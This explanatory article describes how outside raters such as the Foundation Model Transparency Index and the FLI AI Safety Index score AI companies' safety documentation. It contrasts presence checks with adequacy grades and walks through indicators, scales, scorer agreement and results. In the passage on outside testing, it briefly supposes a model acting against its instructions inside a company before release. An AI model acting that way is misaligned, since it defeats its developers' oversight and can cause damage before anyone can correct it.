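# Presence checks and adequacy grades in ratings of AI safety documentation

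## What is rated, and the difference between presence and adequacy

Ratings of AI safety documentation are scores or grades that outside organisations give AI companies for what the companies publish about their models and safety practices. University researchers and non-profit groups produce them. They exist partly because the documents are long. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) read more than 100 pages to score the safety policies of twelve companies, and wrote more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions. A journalist or investor comparing companies will mostly look at the final score.

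The meaning of a rating depends on what the rater was looking for. A *presence indicator* is a yes/no item that gives a company a point if it has disclosed a given fact, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. An *adequacy judgment* assesses a practice, an argument or a body of evidence against a standard. For example, a rater might judge whether the company's tests were hard enough, or whether its argument for releasing the model holds up. A company that publishes a weak set of tests in full detail can therefore do well on presence indicators and still be judged inadequate.

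### The documents

A *system card*, also called a model card, is a document that a company releases with a model to report the model's properties, the tests the company ran and the safeguards it added. It describes one model at one time. A *safety framework* is a standing policy that sets out which severe risks the company tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and how. For example, a company might promise in its framework to add safeguards once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, then report in a new model's system card whether that model can. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve of them, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. California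 law now requires large developers to publish a safety framework.

It matters to raters whether a document states what a company promises to do or records what it has done. SaferAI, the non-profit behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, based its first ratings, in 2024, on all public documents, but has since rated only frameworks. One reason was fairness, since large companies publish more. Another was that system cards vary in depth, even between models from one company. Old papers were also a problem. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults) in 2022, but if its current framework does not mention this, an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic still does it.

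In a *risk report*, a company argues from its test results and safeguards to a conclusion about how much danger its models pose. This is probably the hardest document to reduce to a list of facts, because an argument can contain every expected part and still fail to support its conclusion.

A *transparency report* is organized around a rater's questions. Each report covers one developer and one foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many uses) or family of models (*Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, 2024). Such reports are used mainly for the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which scores companies on 100 yes/no disclosure indicators. For the 2025 edition, the FMTI team gave companies four weeks to submit a report addressing every indicator (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Seven companies did so. The team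 compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from material the companies had published elsewhere, so a transparency report is not always a company's own account.

### The raters

The FMTI comes from researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. The other large index is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), or FLI Index, in which seven experts give nine companies letter grades. SaferAI scores frameworks against 65 weighted criteria that it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. AI Lab Watch is a website by one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, who scores companies on what they do to prevent catastrophe. He last updated it in September 2025.

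METR belongs in this comparison although it gives no scores. It sorts the contents of the twelve frameworks under nine headings and counts how many frameworks have something under each. For example, nine frameworks contain capability thresholds and eight contain conditions for halting development. All twelve contain something on accountability, but an intention to set up oversight is enough to count under that heading.

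### The parts of a rating

Every rating, whoever makes it, has an item, some evidence, a standard, a scale and a total. Suppose that an invented company, Halden, prints this in the system card of its new model:

> Before release, independent experts spent two weeks testing whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. They raised no serious concerns.

The *item* is what the rater wants to know, here whether outsiders tested the model before release. The *evidence* is whatever the rater will consider when scoring it. That could be these two sentences alone, or also Halden's answers to a questionnaire and a newspaper story about the testers. SaferAI would ignore the passage because it appears in a system card, not a framework.

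The *standard* specifies what the evidence must contain. For a yes/no item, it is a *pass standard*, the minimum a disclosure must contain for the rater to award the point. Halden's system card passes if it need only state that outsiders tested the model, but the same card would fail if it had to name them.

Pass standards have changed in this way. Early editions of the FMTI gave a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues concluded that the index had been giving points for useless disclosures, such as that a language model is capable of "text generation". The 2025 edition requires a list of the capabilities that the company specifically optimised for during post-training, the later stage of training that prepares a model for use. A company that earned the point under the old standard could lose it under the new one without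 having withdrawn any information.

The *scale* is the set of scores the rater can give. A yes/no scale has two scores. A longer scale usually needs *anchors*, written descriptions of what a disclosure must show to earn each level. SaferAI's scale has seven levels, at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%, each with an anchor. A company gets 25% if it has addressed the criterion partially "with limited information", and 50% if it has addressed it moderately "with decent information". One reader might give Halden's passage 25% and another 50%, and Stelling and colleagues concede that the boundary between those two levels is not always sharp.

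The *total* combines the items. In the FMTI, Halden's point would be one of a hundred. SaferAI multiplies each criterion by a weight, and the FLI Index averages the panel's grades. Averaging is a problem because levels like SaferAI's form an *ordinal scale*, meaning they have an order, but the distances between them may not be equal or match the numbers on the labels. The step from 25 to 50% adds two and a half times as much to a score as the step from 0 to 10%, but nobody has measured whether the improvement from "limited" to "decent" information is also two and a half times the improvement from silence to a bare mention. The same problem applies to letter grades, which the FLI Index converts to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-) before averaging them.

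### The question and the scale

A rater chooses whether to ask "is it disclosed?" or "is it good?", and separately whether to answer with yes/no or with a grade. These choices can be combined in four ways. A yes/no item can therefore judge quality, and a graded score can measure only how much is disclosed, though people tend to assume otherwise. Here is how a rater might score Halden's two sentences under each combination.

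| | Yes/no scale | Graded scale |
|---|---|---|
| **Is it disclosed?** | Does Halden state that outsiders tested the model before release? *Yes: full point.* | How much does Halden disclose about who tested, how, for how long and with what result? *Length and result only: half a point.* |
| **Is it good?** | Has Halden published enough for another laboratory to repeat the test? *No: nothing.* | How well does this testing support the decision to release? *Perhaps a D.* |

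The scores run from full marks to zero, and no rater has made a mistake.

Most FMTI items are yes/no presence items. For example, the original list, in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), includes whether a company discloses the wages of the people who do its data labour. A company gets the point for disclosing wages even if they are very low, and gets no point if it pays well but doesn't disclose them. A single point can therefore imply little about a company's conduct, though this isn't a flaw in an index meant to measure transparency.

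A yes/no item can also set a demanding standard. Early editions of the FMTI did not clearly define when a company's tests counted as reproducible by outsiders. Wan and colleagues fixed this by requiring the company to release both its code and its prompts, the texts it gives the model. A general description of the test now fails, however fluent, and a company that releases only its prompts scores the same as one that releases nothing. Even with this higher bar, the item covers only whether the disclosure is good enough for someone to rerun the test, so a trivial test would pass if its code and prompts were online. Some of the 2023 items went further into quality. To earn the point on one of them, a company had to have "rigorously evaluated" its model's risks of unintentional harm, so the score depended on what counted as rigorous.

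The simplest graded presence item has three levels: full, partial and none. *Partial credit* is a score for a disclosure or practice that meets part of a criterion. Stelling and colleagues write that scores on SaferAI's seven-level scale reflect the presence of commitments and not their quality, even though seven levels look more like a judgment of quality. Their example is a company that scores well for defining capability thresholds but sets them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. The scoring method cannot detect this problem, nor can it detect when a company that promises outside audits picks auditors who lack the expertise or independence to be useful.

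The wording of the anchors does not quite fit this description. At 75% the approach "demonstrates expertise", and a score of 100% requires "exceptional depth, rigor, and forward-thinking". Applying those phrases seems to require some judgment of quality. The fairest reading may be that SaferAI grades how thoroughly and firmly a company describes a process ("we will" scores higher than "we may consider"), but has no means of grading whether the process works.

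In the FLI Index, a panel grades quality. One item concerns whether unaffiliated experts get "meaningful access" to a model before release, and the panel decides what counts as meaningful. A panelist reading Halden's passage would want to know who paid the experts and whether two weeks is long enough to find anything. The Future of Life Institute asked companies similar questions in its 2026 survey, which covered outside evaluators' financial and governance ties to the company. Panelists can also reach conclusions that a presence check could not. They found some constructive efforts on the risks of future, more powerful systems, but judged them "entirely inadequate".

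These labels fit single items better than whole indexes. The panel combines simple facts, such as whether a company has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, with its other evidence to reach a grade.

### Transparency and safety practice

An index of transparency and an index of safety practice claim to measure different things, so a low score on one does not refute a high score on the other. Anthropic is the clearest case. It has the highest overall grade in the 2026 FLI Index, a C+. In the 2025 FMTI it falls in a middle group of companies with between 26 and 46 points out of 100, and Wan and colleagues gave it at most 3 of the 34 points for what goes into building a model. Those 34 points cover matters such as the sources of training data, energy and water use, and the treatment of data workers. A company could keep all of that secret and still test its models for dangerous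 capabilities with great care. (The dates differ too: the FMTI scored Anthropic on Claude 4, a model from 2025, and the FLI panel saw evidence up to June 2026.)

Ratings of transparency also differ in what they cover. The FLI panel gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, a domain that includes publishing system prompts (a model's standing instructions) and reporting serious incidents, but not training data or energy use. IBM scored 95 points on the FMTI, the highest score in that index's history, but this can't be compared with an FLI verdict on IBM's safety practice because the FLI Index does not cover IBM.

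Two safety indexes can diverge for similar reasons. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the divergence to scope. They score only the explicit commitments in a framework, and Google DeepMind's framework relies on phrases like "if deemed necessary", whereas other raters also count system cards and safety research. They conclude that the ratings complement each other rather than conflict. This explanation works when raters measure different things, but not when they score the same passage on the same question and disagree. In that case, either a rater has misread the passage or the question was too vague to have a single answer.

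### What the raters cannot check

All of these raters work mainly from public documents, and they cannot verify most of what companies claim. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation given the stakes. Its survey adds unpublished information, but this also comes from the companies, and only five of the nine replied. The institute also cannot assess what companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it.

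Stelling and colleagues take frameworks at face value and point out that this can mislead. A company with strong internal practices but a thin document will score too low, while one that writes detailed promises and breaks them will score too high. As an example of a broken promise, they cite xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released its model Grok 4 without a model card.

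Most items concern things that happen inside a company, so the rater has only the company's account of them. A rater who gives Halden its point, or its D, is relying on Halden's statement that it did the two weeks of testing. Some evidence doesn't depend on the company's account. Anyone can confirm that a company has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) by downloading them, and the FLI Index uses results from outside safety benchmarks and press investigations.

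## How a yes/no indicator turns a disclosure into a point

Researchers decide by hand whether each company earns each of the FMTI's 100 points, and they publish their reasons. The "Crawling" indicator is short enough to explain in full.

### One indicator, from question to point

A web crawler is a program that visits websites and copies their pages, and AI companies use crawlers to collect training data. A website owner who objects can list the pages crawlers should not visit in a file called robots.txt. Following the file is voluntary, so the owner needs to know which company runs each crawler and whether the crawler follows it.

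Like every FMTI indicator, "Crawling" has a name, a definition, notes and an example. The definition is a question: if the company crawls the web, what is the crawler's name and how can a website opt out? According to the notes, a company must disclose the name and the opt-out procedure to pass, including whether and how the crawler respects robots.txt. The example is a model answer, in which an imaginary company names its crawler "A" and links to a page about opting out.

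IBM supplied its own evidence, since it was one of the seven companies that submitted a report in 2025. The FMTI team sent these companies a template with all 100 indicators and, for the first time, a model answer for each. Companies could ask for up to two weeks on top of the standard four, because the answers often sit with different internal teams and someone has to clear them for release. IBM's answer, in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, includes the sentence "We often leverage the crawler name IBMCrawlerBot." (CRFM is the Stanford research centre that houses the index.)

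Two members of the team then read the answer and independently scored it 1 or 0. When two scorers disagree, they discuss the answer until they reach a consensus, and they write down a reason for the score. The team sent IBM the full list of scores and reasons and gave it a week to respond. After settling the scores, the team sent IBM the final version to check, then published it. IBM got the point, and the reason in its report is "The crawler IBMCrawlerBot is used with opt-out based on robots.txt".

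The point is a fairly incomplete record of what IBM wrote. The word "often" suggests that IBM sometimes crawls under another name, but the recorded reason omits it. The point also doesn't depend on how much IBM crawled or whether the crawler obeys robots.txt. A website owner who knows the crawler's name could check the site's access logs to see whether it obeys robots.txt, which is a good reason for wanting the name published.

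A company can also earn a point by disclosing that it doesn't do something. The next indicator covers usage data, meaning data from people using the company's own products. IBM got the point by answering that it does not train its Granite models on its business customers' prompts. The sample answer for this indicator, which would also earn the point, is from a company that does train on usage data, taken from its chatbot and its social media platform. OpenAI's entry in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* is "Not disclosed", which did not earn the point.

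OpenAI lost a second point on the next indicator, which covers how a company notifies users that it trains on their data. A company that discloses nothing on one subject can lose several points. Each point counts equally, so subjects with more indicators have more weight in the total. How a company acquired its data accounts for 12 of the 100 points, and basic information about the model accounts for four.

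### Agreement between the scorers

In 2025, the team scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, making 1,300 decisions in all. Wan and colleagues report that the two scorers agreed on 89.4% of them, up from about 85% in each of the earlier editions. This is a good result, because two people awarding points at random, at the final average rate of 41 in 100, would have agreed about 52% of the time.

The two scorers still disagreed 138 times, or between ten and eleven times per company on average. Google finished with 41 points and Amazon with 39. The team resolved every disagreement by going back to the scoring criteria, so the totals aren't necessarily wrong by that much, but another pair of scorers could plausibly have put Amazon ahead.

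The agreement rate also includes many easy decisions. Amazon's report acknowledges that the company does not publicly disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google's does the same for 30. Two scorers can hardly disagree about such an entry, so the rate of disagreement on answers with some content was probably higher than one in ten.

### The threshold

The scoring rule can be written as a formula. Let *q* be the quality of a company's disclosure on an item, meaning how complete and specific it is, and let *s* be the pass standard for that item. Then:

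> **total = the number of items on which *q* ≥ *s***

An item's score depends only on whether *q* meets the standard. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 10 and the standard is 6 on every item. Halden, the invented company from before, makes disclosures of quality 6 on 50 items and none on the other 50, so it scores 50. A rival makes perfect disclosures on 49 items and disclosures of quality 5 on the other 51, so it scores 49. Yet the rival's average quality across all 100 items is 7.45, while Halden's is 3, counting missing disclosures as 0.

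If the standard is 6, improving a disclosure from 5 to 6 earns a point, while improving it from 0 to 5 or from 6 to 10 earns nothing. A company that cares only about its score should therefore stop improving the disclosure once it meets the standard.

In practice nobody measures *q* as a number. A pass standard is usually a short list of things the disclosure must contain, and a disclosure that lacks any of them fails.

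For the 2024 edition, IBM disclosed that it had trained its model on 2.5 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The notes on the data size indicator in Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) require only one significant figure, so "3 trillion" would have earned the same point.

The developer AI21 Labs told the team in 2024 that it had used "768 NVIDIA A100s and 2048 TPUv4s", two types of AI chip. In 2025 it wrote that it had used about 1,500 processors, split roughly 60:40 between Nvidia and Google. The later answer is less precise, but Wan and colleagues note that the score did not change. They also found that Alibaba publishes worked guides to the agent protocols its model supports (standards for connecting AI agents to tools and to each other), while some companies only name the protocols, but all of them get one point.

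Meta narrowly failed the hardware indicator, which requires both the type and the amount of hardware. It disclosed that training Llama 4 took 7.38 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, but not how many chips it used. A year earlier, Meta had met the requirement with "16000 NVIDIA A100s". The newer disclosure is arguably more useful, because an outsider can estimate the total computing power from the type of chip and the hours, but not from the number of chips alone. A separate indicator covers total computing power, and only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, passed it.

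Anthropic similarly lost a point because its policy on keeping and deleting users' data does not make clear what a deletion request does to the training data of models already in training or planned. OpenAI's policy passed, and this is one of only two indicators on which OpenAI has a point and Anthropic does not.

A company also gets no point for explaining why it won't disclose something. Google gave specific reasons for many of its refusals. For example, it argued that exact figures on computing power could help competitors and let bad actors reverse-engineer its model. This scores zero, as does OpenAI's "Not disclosed", although readers learn more from Google's answer and may find it convincing.

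### How the 2025 edition moved the standards

The first two editions used the same 100 indicators. In the 2025 edition, 55 indicators are new, 36 are changed, split or merged versions of old ones, and nine are unchanged. The index's advisory board and outside AI researchers reviewed the new list.

Some of the rewriting was meant to stop the index from giving points for useless disclosures such as "text generation". Any clear description of several capabilities used to be enough, but the index now requires "a list of capabilities that were *specifically optimized* for during post-training". Such a list is more informative. For example, someone worried about cyberattacks would want to know whether the company had trained the model to find security holes.

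Seven of the 13 companies meet the new standard. The others tend to list areas where their models do well, without making clear whether they built those abilities deliberately. Some of those lists might well have met the previous standard.

The team's other important tightening was to require published code and prompts for reproducibility. The effect is clearest in a comparison of the companies that publish test results with those that publish enough for an outsider to repeat the tests.

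| What the company tested | Companies that publish results (of 13) | Companies that publish code and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's capabilities | 12 | 2 (AI21 Labs, IBM) |
| The model's risks | 4 | 1 (IBM) |
| How well safeguards work | 3 | 0 |

The rule also leaves less to the scorer, who no longer has to decide whether a description of the method is good enough.

The team also made some indicators easier to meet. In earlier editions, companies disclosed nothing on several subjects, partly because the indicators required complete lists. Many indicators now require only the top five items, such as the five largest sources of licensed data, and the team was lenient about how companies worked out the ranking.

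Another change helps companies that do not have the information. A developer that trains its model on a cloud company's machines may not know how much electricity the training used. It can now earn the point by stating that it lacks the figure and naming the company that holds it. The team also generally awards the point when a contract forbids disclosure, as long as the developer is clear about the obligation.

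This is fair to the developer, and regulators learn whom to ask. But a point for energy use can then mean either that the developer gave a figure in kilowatt-hours or that it named its cloud supplier, and only the full report shows which. Oddly, a company can also get the point by citing a contract but not by citing its own trade secrets, as Google did.

A company does not earn a point just by mentioning its suppliers' environmental programmes. AI21 Labs wrote in 2025 that its computing providers have sustainability and carbon offset programmes, but Wan and colleagues still list it among the ten companies that disclose none of the key information on environmental impact. The company had given figures for energy and carbon in 2024.

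### The 2025 results

The average score in 2025 was 40.69 out of 100. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and the image-model company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

| Company | Score | Who prepared the report |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | FMTI team |
| Google | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company |
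| DeepSeek | 32 | FMTI team |
| Meta | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | FMTI team |
| Mistral | 18 | FMTI team |
| Midjourney | 14 | FMTI team |
| xAI | 14 | FMTI team |

(The paper also gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 in one passage. The published average comes out right only with 46 and 31.)

Companies scored worst on what goes into building a model, averaging 9.2 points out of 34, and best on how people use the model and what happens after release, averaging 17.8 out of 36. Some indicators did not separate the companies. All 13 publish terms of use and a log of changes to the model, and none discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. Readers need this information to tell whether the model had already seen the answers.

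IBM's result bears on what companies can reasonably disclose, because it earned all 34 points for what goes into building a model and passed six indicators across the whole index that no other company passed. But IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and the models that outside estimates suggest took the most computing power come from the companies that disclose the least about how much they used. Publishing the same information as IBM may do more harm to a company with more to lose.

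The scores also depend on who prepared the report. The seven companies that wrote their own reports average 54 points, and the six whose reports the FMTI team compiled average 25. A company's own report can include unpublished facts, such as how its staff are organised, that researchers can't find on the web. Companies that decline to take part may also be more secretive in general.

Wan and colleagues tested the second explanation with six indicators that depend on something public by nature, such as open model weights, which the team would have found without help. Companies that wrote their own reports average 4.6 of these six points, and the others average 3.5. The companies that didn't write reports do seem more secretive, but this gap is much smaller than the one between the overall scores of 54 and 25. Much of that larger gap probably comes from taking part.

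Comparisons over time need even more care. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The indicators stayed the same in 2024, as *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains, but the team had begun asking companies for reports. In 2025, 91 indicators were new or altered, and the set of companies was different. Of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, seven received lower scores the second time, and the scores alone don't show how much of the drop was due to stricter standards.

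Some points were certainly lost because companies stopped disclosing information. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but disclosed no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Mistral, however, lost its point for open weights because its flagship model in 2025 was closed.

These are still the latest results. The third edition came out on 9 December 2025, when Stanford's AI institute, HAI, announced it in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The Brazilian magazine Exame still described it as the current edition on 13 October 2026, in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*. Citations dated 2026 refer to the same edition, because the paper by Wan and colleagues appeared in a journal that year.

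### What an AI agent got wrong

For the six companies that submitted no report, the FMTI team built an AI agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 to help check what they had disclosed. The agent received each indicator with its definition, notes and example. It could run up to ten searches per indicator, only on the company's own sites, and could read PDF files. It returned a score of 1 or 0, the evidence it had found, what was missing and a justification.

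Team members searched for the same information separately from the agent and then compared the results. On average, the agent found relevant information that the team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that the team had found on eight.

It did best on policies and products, where the information is scattered across many web pages. It found almost nothing new about how companies build their models, and missed more than it added. Wan and colleagues think this is because that information is buried in a few long documents, which someone has to read and understand.

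Most of the people's mistakes were omissions. The agent also missed material, and it returned some that looked relevant but was not. Deciding which material was relevant to the indicator often took "deep domain expertise", so the team checked everything the agent found, and no AI system set any of the published scores.

The agent had the pass standard and instructions to give a 1 only if the company clearly satisfied every criterion, but it could still mistake a passage on the right subject for one that answered the question. A yes/no scale hides the judgment of whether a passage answers the question, because the published result is a 1 or a 0 however hard the decision was. For example, a company's page on how it protects customer data might mention deletion several times without covering what happens to data already used for training. A keyword search would find the page, but someone would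 still have to notice the omission.

The test measured how well the agent found information, not how well it assigned scores, so it doesn't show how often an AI scorer would award the wrong point. It also used Claude 4, a model from 2025, and a newer one might make fewer of these mistakes.

The first edition, in 2023, relied entirely on researchers searching for public information. If they missed as much then as they did in 2025, some companies probably scored too low, though not every relevant disclosure meets the standard for a pass.

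### What speaks for the method

Each point has a written standard and a recorded reason, so a company that objects can say exactly which decision it thinks is wrong. After seeing their first scores in 2025, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators. Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points, mostly because of these responses, though a small part of the change came from the team making its scoring consistent across companies. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Anthropic and DeepSeek took part at this stage although they had submitted no report.

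A rise of almost ten points could mean that the first scores were too low, or that companies published more to earn points. Either way, readers get a more accurate or a fuller report. But the final score partly measures effort, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. A company with the staff to answer every query will score higher than an equally open one that doesn't reply.

Companies can also see from the indicators what to publish, and many then publish it. In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. AI21 Labs, Writer and the German developer Aleph Alpha earned about half of their points from new disclosures. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used and on what hardware.

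Security is another area where a question with a clear pass standard drew disclosures that a general promise had not. Sixteen companies had promised the Biden administration to protect their models' weights from theft, but by the end of 2024 eleven of them had published nothing about how they were doing so. In the 2025 FMTI, eight of 13 companies disclosed their measures. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't directly measure a change, but Wan and colleagues report that the index prompted some of the new disclosures.

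All this depends on companies agreeing to take part, and the share of contacted companies that submitted a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company declined because it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy to write a report.

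## How an expert panel turns evidence into a letter grade

The FLI Index is graded more like an essay than a checklist. Seven experts read a summary of what each company publishes and does, then give letter grades. The Summer 2026 edition came out in July. It is the fourth since November 2024 and the latest listed on the Future of Life Institute's home page.

### The grading sheets

Staff at the institute choose the companies, collect the evidence and arrange it under 37 indicators in six domains. An indicator here is usually a topic, not a yes-or-no question.

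| Domain | Indicators | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Testing by outside experts before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on public safety benchmarks |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Turning a tolerance for risk into thresholds |
| Existential safety | 4 | A strategy for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | The company's legal structure |
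| Information sharing | 10 | Publication of system prompts |

This edition adds two indicators, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on their work for the military. The criteria for the safety frameworks domain come from SaferAI, but the panel does the grading.

Staff put the evidence, which goes up to 3 June 2026, into *grading sheets*, company-by-company tables that the panel reads before grading. For each indicator, staff explain what it covers, why it matters, and what they found on each company.

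For example, the sheet on tests for dangerous capabilities has an entry on biological and chemical weapons for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7. It records the company's conclusion about the risk, its reasons, the five kinds of test it ran and the relevant pages of the system card. The entry for Mistral's Large 3 is "Not Mentioned".

The sheets also quote the EU's code of practice and state laws from California, New York and Illinois. The institute tells reviewers to use these as background, not as a marking scheme. The sheets explain Chinese regulation too, since Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because their regulators expect different things of them. Reviewers decide for themselves how much allowance to make for this.

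The panel's judgment therefore starts from a summary written by staff. Reviewers could open the original documents, many of which are linked in the sheets, but seven busy people are unlikely to reread every system card. If staff leave out an important weakness in a test, the panel may never learn of it.

### From letters to a total

Reviewers give each company one letter grade per domain and can add a short explanation. To grade Google DeepMind on governance, for example, a reviewer reads the evidence on four indicators. Reviewers decide how much each indicator should count, and they grade only the domains they know about.

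The institute then converts the letters to numbers and averages twice:

> **domain score = the average of the reviewers' grades in that domain**
>
> **overall score = the average of the six domain scores**

Indicators have no fixed weights within a domain, but the second average gives each domain a sixth of the total, however many indicators it contains. If a reviewer weights the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four governance indicators makes up 1/24 of that reviewer's verdict, and each of the ten information-sharing indicators makes up 1/60. A company's legal structure would then count two and a half times as much as whether it publishes its system prompts, because the governance domain has fewer indicators.

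The conversion also spaces the grades unevenly. Most neighbouring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 apart, but a D-, the lowest passing grade, is worth 0.7 and an F is worth 0. A reviewer's choice between a D- and an F therefore changes the average about twice as much as a choice between most other neighbouring grades.

### What the standards require

According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers grade against "absolute performance standards". This means that they compare each company with a written description and not with its rivals, so every company could fail. The descriptions are on the grading sheets. This is the scale for governance and accountability, with the number that each letter is worth:

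| Grade | Value | Description |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | "Clear, enforceable accountability across all levels; strong whistleblowing, legal, and oversight systems." |
| B | 3.0 | "Defined governance roles and accountability measures; minor gaps in enforcement or transparency." |
| C | 2.0 | "Basic accountability mechanisms; limited clarity or inconsistent application." |
| D | 1.0 | "Weak governance; vague roles and limited channels for reporting or oversight." |
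| F | 0 | "No credible accountability framework; governance absent or nominal." |

The scale guides grades only loosely. It rules out some grades, since a company with no accountability system can hardly get a B, but it helps much less with companies in the middle. Reviewers have to decide for themselves when a gap stops being minor, or how to grade a company with an excellent legal structure and a record of punishing critics. They can also add a plus or a minus, which the scale does not describe.

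The scale for existential safety depends even more on the reviewer's judgment. A company needs technical methods "likely to prevent catastrophic risks" to earn a B, and researchers disagree about whether any known method meets that standard. One panelist rejected interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". A reviewer with that view would presumably give a low grade to a company that relied on interpretability, even if the company documented its work perfectly. Another expert could agree with every fact in the same sheet and give a higher grade.

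### The grades and the reviewers' reasons

No company received an overall grade above C+.

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
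| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

One of the reviewers' main complaints is that the thresholds in safety frameworks are rarely quantitative. A company might promise to add safeguards once a model gives "significant" help to someone making a weapon, without naming a test or a score. Outsiders then can't tell what evidence would oblige the company to act, and the company can decide what counts as "significant" after seeing the results.

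The reviewers also asked who has the power to stop a release. At OpenAI, executives can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks. The Future of Life Institute could not determine which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment decisions. xAI's framework identifies neither a decision-maker nor an oversight body, and a reviewer concluded that its thresholds are "effectively non-binding".

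Anthropic had promised to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, but its revised policy commits it only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. Reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their commitments too. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, said that companies now plan to release new systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

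The panel had similar doubts about outside testing. It credited OpenAI with the broadest programme, but OpenAI disclosed in the institute's survey that outsiders finished testing only after the company's own staff had been using the model widely for some time. A model can do damage before its public release, for instance if someone steals it or it acts against its instructions inside the company. Reviewers also objected that Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers, which makes the testing less independent.

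### Whistleblowing as a worked case

Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. They cover whether the company's policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up.

The indicator for publication has three main tiers, for companies that publish nothing, fragments or the full whistleblowing policy. Within the top tier, a company does better if outsiders can read the policy without internal documents, and better still if it publishes figures on how many reports it receives and what happens to them. Anthropic and OpenAI have public policies. Google has a public code of conduct with some reporting channels, but no public whistleblowing policy. Meta publishes a harassment policy, but its main whistleblower policy is available only to the people it covers.

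The institute's staff did the first round of scoring for quality. They split the subject into 29 items, most from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and scored each from 0 to 10. One item is whether the company must acknowledge a report within seven days. OpenAI scored 10 on this and every other company scored 0. Other items cover anonymous reporting, appeals, and protection for employees who report that the company has broken its own safety framework.

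Google scored 5.6 for overall quality, about the same as Anthropic (5.7) and OpenAI (5.4), because it described its unpublished policy in the survey. A rater who treated publication as a sign of quality would have missed this similarity. Not publishing the policy counted against Google in the first indicator and on one of the 29 items, where it got 2 out of 10 for how easily people can find the policy.

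The small differences between Google, Anthropic and OpenAI don't mean much. The overall figure is an average of five category scores, and the categories have four to eight items each, so some items count twice as much as others. A plain average of all 29 items would put Google very slightly ahead of the other two.

For the third indicator, conduct, staff looked for documented cases of retaliation, agreements that stop people from criticising the company, and resignations over safety. Here the sheet does suggest a weighting, with evidence from the past two years counting double so that companies benefit from reforming.

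| Company | Is the policy public? | Quality, out of 10 | Evidence on conduct | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 5.7 | No recent retaliation reported | B |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | Fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature, citing sexual discrimination | C |
| Google DeepMind | No | 5.6 | Several retaliation complaints, some of which Google disputes | C- |
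| Meta | In part | 4.7 | Enforces a non-disparagement agreement against a former director | D+ |

The former director is Sarah Wynn-Williams, who wrote a memoir about her time at Facebook. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable as written, but marked the company down for "actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and other cases of suppressing dissent".

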